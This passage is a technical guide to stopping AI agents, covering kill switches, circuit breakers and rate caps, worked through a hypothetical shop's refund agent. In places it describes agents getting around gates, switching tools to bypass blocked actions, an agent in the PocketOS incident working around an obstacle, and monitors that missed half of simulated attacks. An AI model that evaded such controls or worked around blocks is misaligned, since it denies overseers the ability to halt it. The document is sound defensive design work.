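4. Once a person or a monitor has ended the job, the engine refuses its requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while all model output passes through a few uniform paths. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's ordinary code may keep running without the model. In the shop, a simple retry routine could keep sending refunds after the model had stopped.

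Cutting off one model may not stop an agent. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen notes that the surrounding program, or harness, can switch to a model from another company. A gate in front of the tools still blocks the refund, whichever model the harness uses.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Method | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
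| Refuse new actions at the gate | Every action that needs the gate's permission | Released actions, the model itself, and any path around the gate |
| Refuse model output | The agent's next decision | Tool calls already requested and retries in ordinary code |
| End the process | The agent loop and any threads inside it | Subagents on other machines, queued work and payments already sent |
| Revoke credentials | New calls with those credentials, even on paths nobody had listed | Accepted payments, and calls with any other key the agent holds |
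| Cut network access | New contact with outside services | Local work and anything another service has already accepted |
| Hold the queues | Work that is waiting for another program | Work that the other program has already picked up |

Each method also has side effects. Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, including the staff's refund screen if the shop never gave the agent its own key. Cutting the network can stop logs from reaching investigators, and it prevents the agent's tools from cleaning up. Ending a process erases anything it held only in memory, such as a record that it had just sent a payment.

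In an emergency, the shop should pause the program that reads the refund queue, leave the entries in place and have a person review them. Letting the remaining work finish, which engineers often call "draining" the queue, would pay every refund the faulty agent had added.

Refusing actions at the gate is usually the best first step, because it is fast and destroys nothing. If the payment log shows refunds that never passed the gate, staff can revoke the payment key next. Ending processes and cutting the network are appropriate when an agent has found a way around the gate or appears to be under someone else's control.

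All of these methods depend on owning the equipment or having an account on it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* observes that during the Hugging Face incident the models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so someone could ultimately have cut the power. An agent that had copied itself to rented machines elsewhere couldn't be stopped that way. The shop's agent runs on a model that another company hosts, so the shop can cut off the agent's access to its tools but can't switch off the model.

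### How long a stop takes

The time from the start of the trouble to the last harmful effect has four parts:

*stopping time = detection + decision + propagation + effect*

Detection lasts until a person or a monitor notices the trouble, and decision lasts until someone presses the stop. Propagation lasts until the stop reaches every gate. Effect lasts until the actions already past the gate finish, such as a refund that a payment service takes a few seconds to process.

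Propagation delay is the easiest part to overlook, because the button appears to work at once. Pan traces the route of a typical stop flag through a commercial settings service in *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*. The change takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the service and one to three seconds to spread between its databases. A cache may then serve the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and each program checks for changes only once a minute. In the worst case, the stop takes about two minutes, because a program fetches the old value just before the cache expires and doesn't check again for another minute.

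| How the stop reaches the gate | Example delay |
|---|---|
| The gate reads the record before each action | Milliseconds |
| Pushed flag: a server sends the change to every program | Milliseconds to a few seconds |
| Cached permission, as in Control Room | Up to 35 seconds |
| Polled flag: each program checks once a minute | Up to a minute, or about two behind a cache |
| Credential expiry, with keys that last 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
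| Redeployment: engineers release new code without the agent | Minutes to tens of minutes |

The times for pushed flags, polled flags and redeployment are typical values from Pan's personal blog, not measurements. The 15-minute key is an invented example. In the runaway loop, a one-minute delay after someone presses the emergency stop would cost the shop up to another $480, and an eight-minute redeployment would cost up to $3,840.

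OpenAI attributes the 35-second delay to a cache that helps Control Room handle its volume of requests, and is trying to eliminate the delay. A shop that pays a few refunds a minute has far less traffic, so its gate can read the record every time.

Credential expiry is slow, but it works even when the stop message can't reach the agent, so it is a useful backup to a faster stop. A short-lived key is a form of lease, a permission to act that expires unless renewed. To stop the agent, the shop declines the next renewal. A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but requires more frequent renewals, which can fail.

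Detecting a problem and deciding to stop an agent often take much longer than propagating the stop. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a concern, and responders then had their own 30 minutes. If those targets still apply, an hour could pass before Control Room's 35 seconds begin. OpenAI can shorten this by letting a monitor order the stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company has said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But a false alarm would then interrupt work before anyone had looked at it. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often that happens.

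Some faults never trigger an alarm, and a fast stop doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. Axios also describes Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, reported with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten trials, the monitoring never caught half of the 40 simulated attacks, and it caught only eight every time.

Pan recommends that the instructions for staff state the expected delay and when to try the next method. The shop's instructions might tell a worker to press the refund stop, watch the payment log for ten seconds, and revoke the payment key if refunds continue. Those times need to come from drills, because a software update can lengthen the delay without anyone noticing.

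### Stopping halfway through a refund

Keeping the power on is sometimes the safer way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor could brake it within seconds. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories, which have rough equivalents for an agent.

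| Category | Machine | Half-done refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Abandon it: end the process wherever it has got to |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Finish it: let the tool complete and record this refund, then end the process |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Hold it: keep the agent's work in place and refuse its actions until a person decides |

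An emergency stop on a machine must cut power (stop category 0 or 1), because a machine that still has power could start moving again. An agent on hold poses a similar risk because it keeps its credentials and its plan. A hold is safe only if the gate reliably refuses every action the agent proposes.

The shop can safely abandon a refund that has not reached its commit point. After that point, ending the process no longer prevents the payment and may stop the tool from recording it. A staff member who sees no refund on the order might then pay the customer again, so the tool should finish writing its record before it stops.

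If a refund is in progress when the emergency stop is triggered, the tool should finish it in fixed code, without giving the model another turn, because the model may be causing the problem. Finishing also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the shop ends the process and marks the refund as uncertain so that a person can check it with the payment service.

Holding a task is useful when the stop may be a false alarm. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running models that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. A task that has run for hours can then resume without starting again. The shop's refunds take seconds, so holding them saves little work.

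### Undoing what has already happened

Compensation is an action that offsets one that has already taken effect, such as charging a customer $40 to reverse a mistaken refund. Programmers often write a compensating action for each step of a long task and, if the task fails, run those actions in reverse order. They call this arrangement a saga.

Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for its open agent-governance toolkit, combines a kill switch with a saga. To stop an agent, a program gives the switch the agent's identity, its session, a reason and a list of unfinished steps. The switch records the stop. The preview version cannot pass the steps to a substitute agent, so it treats them all as work to reverse and marks each one as compensated.

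The caller must supply that list, so a step missing from it gets no compensation. The steps in the tutorial's example carry only their own names and the name of their workflow, with no instructions for reversing them. A builder should test that the money is actually returned or the record restored, rather than trust the word "compensated" in the log.

Compensation has limits that no toolkit can remove. After a mistaken email, the shop can only send a correction, and the customer may already have acted on the first message. Taking back a refund may require the customer's consent, and the card may have expired. Trying to take back refunds can also do harm if the shop has misjudged which ones were wrong.

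The emergency stop can also block repairs. A compensating charge is an action, so a gate that blocks all actions will block it too, and the charge can't run once staff have revoked the key or cut the network. The shop can run repairs under a separate identity that only staff can use, with permission to correct listed orders and nothing else.

### Latching and resetting

A stop that clears itself when the errors end would let the refund loop begin again. The stop should therefore stay on until someone clears it, even if the gate restarts. If the gate stored the stop only in memory, a crash or a routine update would clear it without anyone deciding to.

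The agent's process must also stay stopped. Many hosting systems automatically restart a program that ends, so a stopped agent may be running again within seconds. It can do little while the gate still refuses its actions, but if staff only ended the process, the restarted agent can carry on as before.

Under ISO 13850, resetting a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only permits a restart, which takes a separate command. Otherwise, a worker who released the button could set the machine moving while a colleague still had a hand in it. For an agent, the equivalent danger is releasing a backlog of actions. If 100 refunds are waiting when the manager resets the stop, all of them could go out within a minute, along with actions that staff approved before anyone knew about the fault.

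The shop could restart in this order:

1. Find the cause, or keep the affected tool switched off.
2. Compare the gate's log with the payment service's log, and settle every uncertain refund.
3. Go through the queue and delete the entries that the fault produced.
4. Cancel the approvals that staff gave before the stop.
5. Issue new credentials to replace any that staff revoked.
6. Reset the stop.
7. Start one agent with a separate command and watch it before starting the others.

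Conditions may need to change before work resumes after a stop. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident and resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell emergency stops for agents. The descriptions below come from Axios and from TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, which largely repeat the companies' own claims.

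| Product | What the company says it stops | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | A request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs | An operator |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | A running agent, its relaunch on chosen machines, and its access to the company network | An authorized administrator |
| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | An individual agent, or its access to particular tools and data | A user |
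| JetStream Security | An individual agent, while other AI work continues | The organization using it |
| Trust3 AI Agent DOS | An agent | A person, or the product itself when a security score falls too low |

Salesforce's MuleSoft offers the widest choice of scopes in this group, though Axios mentions no scope that covers an agent together with its subagents. CrowdStrike's product handles agents that relaunch after being stopped, which a simple process kill does not. When first released, it stopped agents at a gateway, and the ability to stop them on the endpoint (the machine where the agent runs) was due later.

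Neither article gives a stopping time for any of the products or explains what happens to half-finished work. A buyer needs this information and proof that the product covers every path on the shop's own list. MuleSoft claims that its stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, and a buyer can test this with a harmless agent that holds a second key.

Knowing when to stop an agent, and which one to stop, may be harder than stopping it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that a team must first detect the harm and identify the right agent in time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in detection, but the September incident supports the wider point that a working stop button is not enough.

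The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution.

### Laws and official guidance

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This wording leaves room for a controlled stop, because an immediate cut may not leave the system in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk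 class, though a shop should check its own case.

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance is not legally binding. It recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its work afterwards, and that agents by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It also recommends measures that support the design of the stop itself: a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire when the job ends, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

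The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organizations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. It also recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and break the connection between the agent and its model, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

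Members of the US Congress introduced several bills after the Hugging Face incident. ITPro and the other reports below don't mention any of them becoming law.

| Bill | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July 23) | Make large AI developers able to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order it | In committee, and stalled by September 20 |
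| Stop Rogue AI Act (September 15) | Have the standards agency NIST write standards for controlling agents | Introduced |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Provide for emergency shutdown of AI systems | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on September 16 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House, September 24) | Provide for human control through an emergency button | Introduced |

The AI Kill Switch Act is with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Alex Goryachev, and The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) describes it as stalled. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, as TechTarget explains, so it would not require the shop to build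 anything.

Computer Weekly reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, supports the bill because no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a government order is unlikely to end a cyber intrusion quickly. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The September run gives Steinhauser's argument some support, since even a leading developer's automatic stop failed when it was needed, but it doesn't show that a government order would have been any faster.

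On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study a kill switch for advanced AI systems, according to The Indian Express. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

A shop can also lose its agent when someone else stops it. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June because of an order that was not aimed at most of them. A business that depends on one model needs a second supplier or enough staff to handle refunds by hand.

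### Too late, or too disruptive

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued in November 2026 that the way to make AI safer is better engineering rather than a kill switch. In Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he compares the switch to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for drivers who normally rely on the ordinary brakes and steering. He wants an agent to have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer.

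He is right about the order of importance. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which happened too fast for anyone to press a stop button. AWS sells the kind of infrastructure he recommends, but that doesn't weaken the example.

The other objection is that a stop can do more damage than the fault. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that workflows built around a model could fail overnight if someone shuts it down too readily. This is a strong argument against relying only on a fleet-wide stop. A worker will also hesitate less to halt only refunds than to shut down the whole support desk.

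Permissions can't replace the emergency stop. In the runaway loop, the agent used only its permission to issue refunds, which the shop had deliberately given it. Better monitoring can't replace the stop either, because in OpenAI's September run the alert worked but the automatic stop didn't.

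## Setting a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker trips automatically, so its designer must decide in advance what to measure, where to set the limit, which actions to block, and how those actions can resume.

### Closed, open and half-open

A breaker of the ordinary kind, which counts failed calls, would guard the shop's refund tool as follows:

1. While the breaker is closed, refunds go through. The breaker keeps a window of recent results, such as the last 20, and notes which of them failed.
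2. After each new result, it checks whether the window holds a minimum sample and whether the share of failures has reached a threshold. If both are true, the breaker opens.
3. While the breaker is open, the gate refuses every refund without contacting the payment service.
4. After a waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and the gate lets one refund through as a trial.
5. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and starts an empty window. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another full wait.

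In pseudocode:

```
WINDOW = 20            # how many results to keep
MIN_SAMPLE = 20        # never trip on fewer results than this
THRESHOLD = 0.5        # share of failures that trips the breaker
WAIT = 60 seconds

may_proceed(action):
    if state is CLOSED: return ALLOW
    if now < timer + WAIT: return REFUSE
    state = HALF_OPEN
    trial = action.id
    timer = now
    return ALLOW

record_result(action, failed):
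    if state is HALF_OPEN and action.id == trial:
        if failed:
            state = OPEN
            timer = now
        else:
            state = CLOSED
            results = empty list
    else if state is CLOSED:
        add failed to results, keeping the last WINDOW of them
        if length(results) >= MIN_SAMPLE
           and share_failed(results) >= THRESHOLD:
            state = OPEN
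            timer = now
            alert staff
```

Each function has to run as one uninterruptible step, or two agents that ask at the same moment could both get the trial. The code checks the trial's identifier because a refund that began before the breaker opened may finish during the trial, and its result is not evidence that the service has recovered. Refusing a call does not restart the timer, because an agent that retried every five seconds could then hold the breaker open forever. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* warns against letting later calls keep extending the wait.

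Sometimes a trial never returns a result. The code above then allows another after a further wait, as Netflix's breaker library, Hystrix, does (Netflix, 2012). The Java library resilience4j waits indefinitely by default (resilience4j, *CircuitBreaker*). A trial is also wasted if a later check refuses it, so the order of the checks matters.

The designer must also choose which results go into the window. If the agent makes ten lookups for every refund and one breaker counts them all, every refund can fail while the failure rate stays at 9%. A refund that fails because the customer's card has expired does not mean the payment service is broken, so the breaker should ignore it. Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* suggests separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three connection failures.

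A breaker doesn't limit how many actions run at once. With resilience4j, if 20 calls are made together while the breaker is closed, all 20 go ahead, even with a window of 15. An agent that requests 20 refunds in one step could therefore issue them all before the first result arrives.

### Published defaults

The Spring Cloud manual's chapter *Circuit Breaker* gives Hystrix's defaults, except for the waiting time, which comes from Today Software Magazine. Microsoft (2025) lists the defaults for its .NET extension. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example settings for agents and recommends adjusting them to each service.

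| Breaker | Window | Minimum sample | Trips at | Wait before a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hystrix | 10 seconds | 20 calls | 50% failures | 5 seconds |
| resilience4j | Last 100 calls | 100 calls | 50% failures | 60 seconds |
| Microsoft's .NET extension | 30 seconds | 100 calls | 10% failures | 5 seconds |
| AWS's examples for agents | 60 seconds | None given | 50% errors, or 5 timeouts in a row | 30 seconds |

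Most of these settings suit a busy web service and would do little for the shop. In the runaway loop, the agent repeats a $40 refund every five seconds. Hystrix's ten-second window would hold two or three of those refunds, but it needs 20 before it can trip. Microsoft's 30-second window would hold about six of the required 100. With resilience4j's defaults, the loop alone would take more than eight minutes to fill the window, and the shop would lose $4,000 by then. AWS's rule of five timeouts in a row would limit the loss to $200, provided that the tool reports the lost confirmation as a timeout.

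### What an agent breaker should measure

An agent breaker has to protect everyone else from the caller, even when every wrong refund succeeds, so it needs signals other than errors.

Most of the state machine can stay the same, but it responds to signs of harm instead of failures. Some signs are visible before an action runs, so the gate can refuse the action that would cross the limit. Ugbomeh (2026), in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, recommends checking before and after each tool call, since some risks lie in what the agent intends and others in what the tool returns. The thresholds below are invented examples for the shop.

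| Signal | Trips on | Honest work that could trip it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | A third refund on one order | An order with several faulty items |
| Refunds per customer | More than $300 to one customer in a week | A customer who returns a large order in parts |
| New resources | A third customer's orders in one conversation | A parent asking about the children's orders |
| Refusals by later checks | Five policy refusals in one conversation | A badly written policy rule |
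| Spending speed | More than $300 in ten minutes through one agent | A product recall |

**Repeated actions.** Researchers have studied this signal more than the others. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. In all six Qwen and Gemini models compared, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one (48% versus 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). This makes loops a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that they cause failures, because hard tasks may cause both.

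Agents loop more when the surrounding program shortens their history to save space. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of the latest call from 300 histories of a small model, Qwen3-8B, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. A long support conversation could lose the record of a refund in the same way, so the gate should keep its own count.

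Faults in ordinary code cause loops too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 loops without a firm limit across 47 of them. In one loop, the program kept asking the model for a plan until it could parse the reply, with no cap on attempts.

Sources differ on how many repeated actions are too many. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests agents for hallucinated behavior, argues that three identical actions go beyond ordinary human trial and error. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding agent OpenHands sets the limit at four identical actions in a row with the same result. That rule misses an agent that alternates between a refund and a lookup. The rule in OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), would catch this pattern because it looks for three identical calls anywhere in the last 20.

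Both agents compare whole calls, so a refund of $40.00 followed by one of $39.99 would look like two different actions. The shop should count refunds per order, whatever the amount. It can set a much looser limit on lookups. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repetition in successful runs too, and treats it as a reason to call for help rather than as proof of failure.

The gate can block each duplicate refund, but the agent may keep proposing them. When Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. Larger models may respond better. A run of refusals is still a good reason to stop the conversation and hand it to a person, because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden refunds may eventually propose one that the rules miss.

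Counting refunds per customer catches a fraudster who talks the agent into a small refund on each of ten orders. Counting customers per conversation catches a planted instruction that sends the agent through other people's accounts. Ugbomeh lists this kind of spread across accounts, along with attempts to use forbidden tools, among the signs that an agent is drifting from its task.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a breaker against attacks that run up an agent's model bill by making its prompts grow. Its strict setting trips if the prompt grows by more than 5,000 tokens in one turn. It also trips on a smaller increase if that increase exceeds both 2,000 tokens and twice the length of the first prompt. Without the 2,000-token floor, a conversation that began with a one-line greeting would trip the breaker almost at once.

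The shop could set a breaker of the same form for money, which would trip at $300 in refunds within ten minutes, or at five times the usual amount if that is also more than $100. In the runaway loop, the $300 limit alone would block the eighth refund, after the shop had paid out $280. Unlike a spending cap, this breaker can keep refunds blocked until somebody finds the cause.

A single risk score that adds up all these signals can stay low even when one signal is strong. Ugbomeh's short example program pauses a run at a score of 0.6 and halts it at 0.8, but writes, which would include refunds, add at most 0.05. In the runaway loop, which contains no suspicious text, the score could never pass 0.55. The run would end only at the program's separate limits of 25 tool calls or two minutes, after about $1,000 in refunds. Separate breakers avoid this problem and make it easier to explain to staff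 why one has tripped.

### Blocking the effect, not just the tool

An agent that can't use one tool may try another. Ugbomeh describes agents that change tools, scope and arguments until something succeeds. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks in which an essential tool keeps failing. An agent fails such a task if it works around the broken tool and presents the result as complete. The agent in the PocketOS incident also worked around an obstacle.

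If the breaker blocks only the refund tool, the shop's agent might instead send a gift voucher or mark the order "refund due" for the nightly payment job. The breaker should therefore cover every tool that can send money or its equivalent out of the shop. The shop can identify these tools from the list of paths it drew up when it placed its gate.

AWS recommends that an agent fall back on equivalent tools when a tool fails. That makes sense when an order-lookup service is down and a copy of the data is available, but it defeats a breaker that tripped because the refunds were wrong. The shop needs to record why the breaker tripped and allow fallbacks only for outages.

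The wording of a refusal matters for the same reason. OpenDev's warning about a repeated call ends by advising the agent to "try a different approach". That helps an agent that keeps failing to read a missing file, but it encourages one that has just sent three refunds to find another way to pay. The shop's message could state that all payments on this order have stopped and that the agent should pass the customer to a member of staff.

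### Partial failures

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Marc Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, argues that breakers can make outages worse. Modern systems are designed to fail in parts, Brooker writes, and breakers turn these partial failures into complete ones. The example is a database that splits its records among three machines by the first letter of the key. If the A–H machine is overloaded, calls about Aaron fail while calls about Jane and Tracy succeed. A breaker for the whole database would either trip and block the calls about Jane and Tracy too, or not trip and have no effect.

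The shop would have this problem if one bank stopped accepting refunds. A single breaker could block refunds to customers of every other bank.

The usual reply is to make the breakers narrower, with one for each machine or each bank. Brooker doubts that callers can do this well, because they seldom have enough information about the service's internals to predict whether a particular call will work. This objection is serious for breakers that detect outages but weaker for breakers that detect harm, because the proposed action includes the order, the customer and the conversation. The gate can therefore block one order without information about how the payment service works.

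A tripped breaker should block every tool that can send money, but only for the order, customer or conversation that tripped it. If three conversations trip their breakers within ten minutes, a wider breaker can stop all refunds, since the fault probably lies in something the conversations share, such as the model or the instructions.

A breaker can also limit the damage by blocking only repeats. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) examines a breaker that stops retries when failures are common but always lets the first attempt through. In the shop, this would end the loop over the lamp and still let every other customer receive a first refund, but it would not help if the first refunds were wrong.

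### Working out the threshold

A low threshold stops a fault sooner but trips more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a breaker trips when at least 10 of the last 20 refunds fail, each refund fails with probability *p* in normal conditions, and the failures are independent. The chance that a window trips falsely is then

*P*(at least 10 failures) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>20 − *k*</sup>, for *k* from 10 to 20.

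C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 refunds fail. The probability that at least 10 fail is about 0.000007 at a normal failure rate of 10% and about 0.048 at a rate of 30%.

If the shop's agents together issue 2,000 refunds a day, they fill 100 separate windows of 20. At a 10% failure rate, the shop can expect one false trip in nearly four years. At 30%, it can expect about five a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

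The next table keeps the normal rate at 10% and lowers the threshold. The fourth column gives the chance that the breaker trips in a single window when a fault makes 40% of refunds fail.

| Failures in 20 that trip the breaker | False-trip chance per window | False trips at 100 windows a day | Chance of catching the 40% fault | Most refunds sent before a trip if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000007 | One in nearly four years | 24% | 10 |
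| 7 | 0.0024 | One in about four days | 75% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.043 | About four a day | 95% | 5 |

The last column assumes that the window is already full. In a total failure, lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 would save at most five refunds, or $200 at $40 each. It would help more with partial faults, which the higher threshold would often miss. If each false trip takes staff 15 minutes, false trips would take up about an hour a day at a threshold of 5 and a few minutes a day on average at 7.

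Real breakers will trip more often than the table suggests. A breaker with a sliding window checks the failure count after every refund, so it has 2,000 chances a day to trip falsely instead of 100. The false-trip rate could therefore be up to 20 times higher, which for a threshold of 10 means about one false trip every 70 days. Failures also tend to cluster, for example when the payment service is briefly unreliable, and the formula doesn't account for this.

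Small samples make the measured failure rate noisier. With only four refunds per window and a normal failure rate of 10%, a breaker with a 50% threshold would trip falsely in about 5% of windows. Narrow breakers have this problem because each one covers less traffic. Brooker simulated 100 callers, each with its own breaker, and the breakers began to trip at around half the failure rate he expected. Spreading the same traffic across more callers made premature trips more of a problem. He notes that sharing state between breakers would help but would add complexity. A shop that sends all its refunds through one gate already has a shared record.

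A single order will never have enough refunds to calculate a rate, so a fixed count works better. A third refund on the same lamp is suspicious no matter how many refunds the shop has issued that day.

The shop can measure its normal rates before it lets a breaker block anything. With the METRICS_ONLY setting, resilience4j records results but never opens the breaker. After a few weeks, the shop could replay those records against several thresholds and choose the lowest one whose false trips its staff can handle. It should repeat this after changing the model, because a new model may make more calls or fail in different ways.

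### Automatic recovery or a human reset

AWS favors automatic recovery. It warns in its guidance for agents that relying on people alone scales poorly and can turn routine faults into incidents. Automatic recovery is sound for outages because a successful trial is direct evidence that the service works again, so an engineer doesn't need to check.

The trial refund is much less useful when the agent is at fault. If the breaker tripped on spending speed, a single refund will always look slow, so the trial will pass and the breaker will close. If it tripped on a pattern of wrong refunds, another wrong refund can succeed and close it.

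The trials also cost money. In the runaway loop, each one sends another $40 before the error comes back.

| Wait before each trial | Further loss after the breaker trips |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds, as in Hystrix | $480 a minute, the same as with no breaker |
| 30 seconds, as in AWS's example | $80 a minute |
| 60 seconds, as in resilience4j | $40 a minute |
| Until a person resets it | Nothing |

So a breaker that trips after five errors limits the loss to $200 only if it then stays open. For genuine payment outages, the shop can avoid the problem by checking whether the service answers a request that sends no money, such as one to read the status of an old refund.

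| What tripped the breaker | How it should close |
|---|---|
| Errors or timeouts on lookups | Automatically, after a successful lookup |
| Errors or timeouts on refunds | Automatically after a harmless trial, but any refund with an unknown outcome stays blocked until a person checks it |
| Repeated refunds on one order | A person checks that order, while others continue |
| Refunds per customer | A person reviews the customer's account |
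| New resources or repeated refusals | A person reads the conversation |
| Spending speed | A person finds the cause, or confirms an innocent one such as a recall |

Existing libraries can support a human reset. In resilience4j, a breaker in the FORCED_OPEN state rejects every call until a person or other code changes its state. An alert handler could put the breaker in that state after a serious trip. In the pseudocode above, an infinite WAIT has the same effect, as long as the breaker's state survives a restart. Hystrix also has a setting that forces the breaker closed, letting every call through. The agent should have no access to either control.

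A person can also allow a single action without resetting the breaker. When an OpenDev agent repeats a call after a warning, the program pauses and prompts the user to allow the call or break the loop. "Allow" permits the action once, and detection then starts again. Similarly, a support worker could approve a third refund on an order with three broken lamps without allowing a fourth.

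## Setting rate caps and budgets

A rate cap limits the harm even from faults that a circuit breaker can't detect, because it counts the agent's actions whether or not they are wrong. Its designer has to decide what to count, how much to allow and which agents share the allowance.

### The token bucket

A common design for a rate cap is the token bucket, which holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each action takes one token, and the gate refuses an action when the bucket is empty. These tokens are unrelated to the units of text that a model processes.

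The shop might give its agent a bucket of five refunds that refills at 20 an hour, or one every three minutes:

```
CAPACITY = 5             # b, the largest burst
REFILL = 20 per hour     # r, the long-run rate

try_take(cost):          # runs as one uninterruptible step
    level = min(CAPACITY, level + REFILL * (now - last))
    last = now
    if cost > level: return REFUSE
    level = level - cost
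    return ALLOW
```

In any period of length *t*, the agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions. Each action uses one token, and the bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period starts and gains at most *rt* during it. The shop's agent can therefore issue at most 25 refunds in any hour.

In the runaway loop, where the agent refunds $40 every five seconds, this bucket allows eight refunds ($320) in the ten minutes before a staff member presses the emergency stop. The cap of 20 refunds per clock hour allows all 20 ($800) in under two minutes. Over an unattended eight-hour night, the bucket does no better than the cap because its long-run rate is the same. It would allow 165 refunds ($6,600).

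### Fixed windows and lifetime budgets

The cap of 20 per clock hour is called a fixed window. It is easy to build and explain, but an agent can use one hour's allowance just before eleven o'clock and the next hour's just after. A lifetime budget gives the agent a fixed amount for a conversation or task. It never refills, and the agent has to stop when the budget runs out.

| Cap | Example | Most refunds in any hour | Most refunds in any 24 hours |
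|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 20 per clock hour | 40 | 500 |
| Token bucket | 5, refilling at 20 an hour | 25 | 485 |
| Lifetime budget | 3 per conversation | 3 in that conversation | 3 in that conversation |

A lifetime budget is the tightest of these, and it suits work with a natural end. But a fraudster can get around a per-conversation budget by starting a new conversation, so the shop also needs a cap that covers all conversations. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends three limits on an agent's running costs, one for each pass around the agent loop, one for each task and one for each day. The gate should apply these limits outside the agent's own code and before each call, because an alert sent after the money is spent comes too late to prevent the loss.

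AWS also suggests slowing an agent down as it nears a daily budget and cutting off only runaway sessions. Slowing the agent works well for lookups and model calls, where a delay only loses time. The code has to impose the delay, since the models in Munirathinam's tests ran just as many commands after receiving a message to slow down.

### Counting more than calls

A cap on the number of calls would not stop a single mistaken refund of $4,000. The gate therefore needs a separate cap on each quantity that can cause harm, and it has to measure that quantity before the action runs.

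| Quantity | What a cap on calls would allow | How to measure it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One refund of $4,000 | Read the amount in the request |
| Recipients | One email to 50,000 people | Expand any mailing list, then count the addresses |
| Records changed | One command that rewrites every order | Make the change in a transaction, and cancel it if it touches too many rows |
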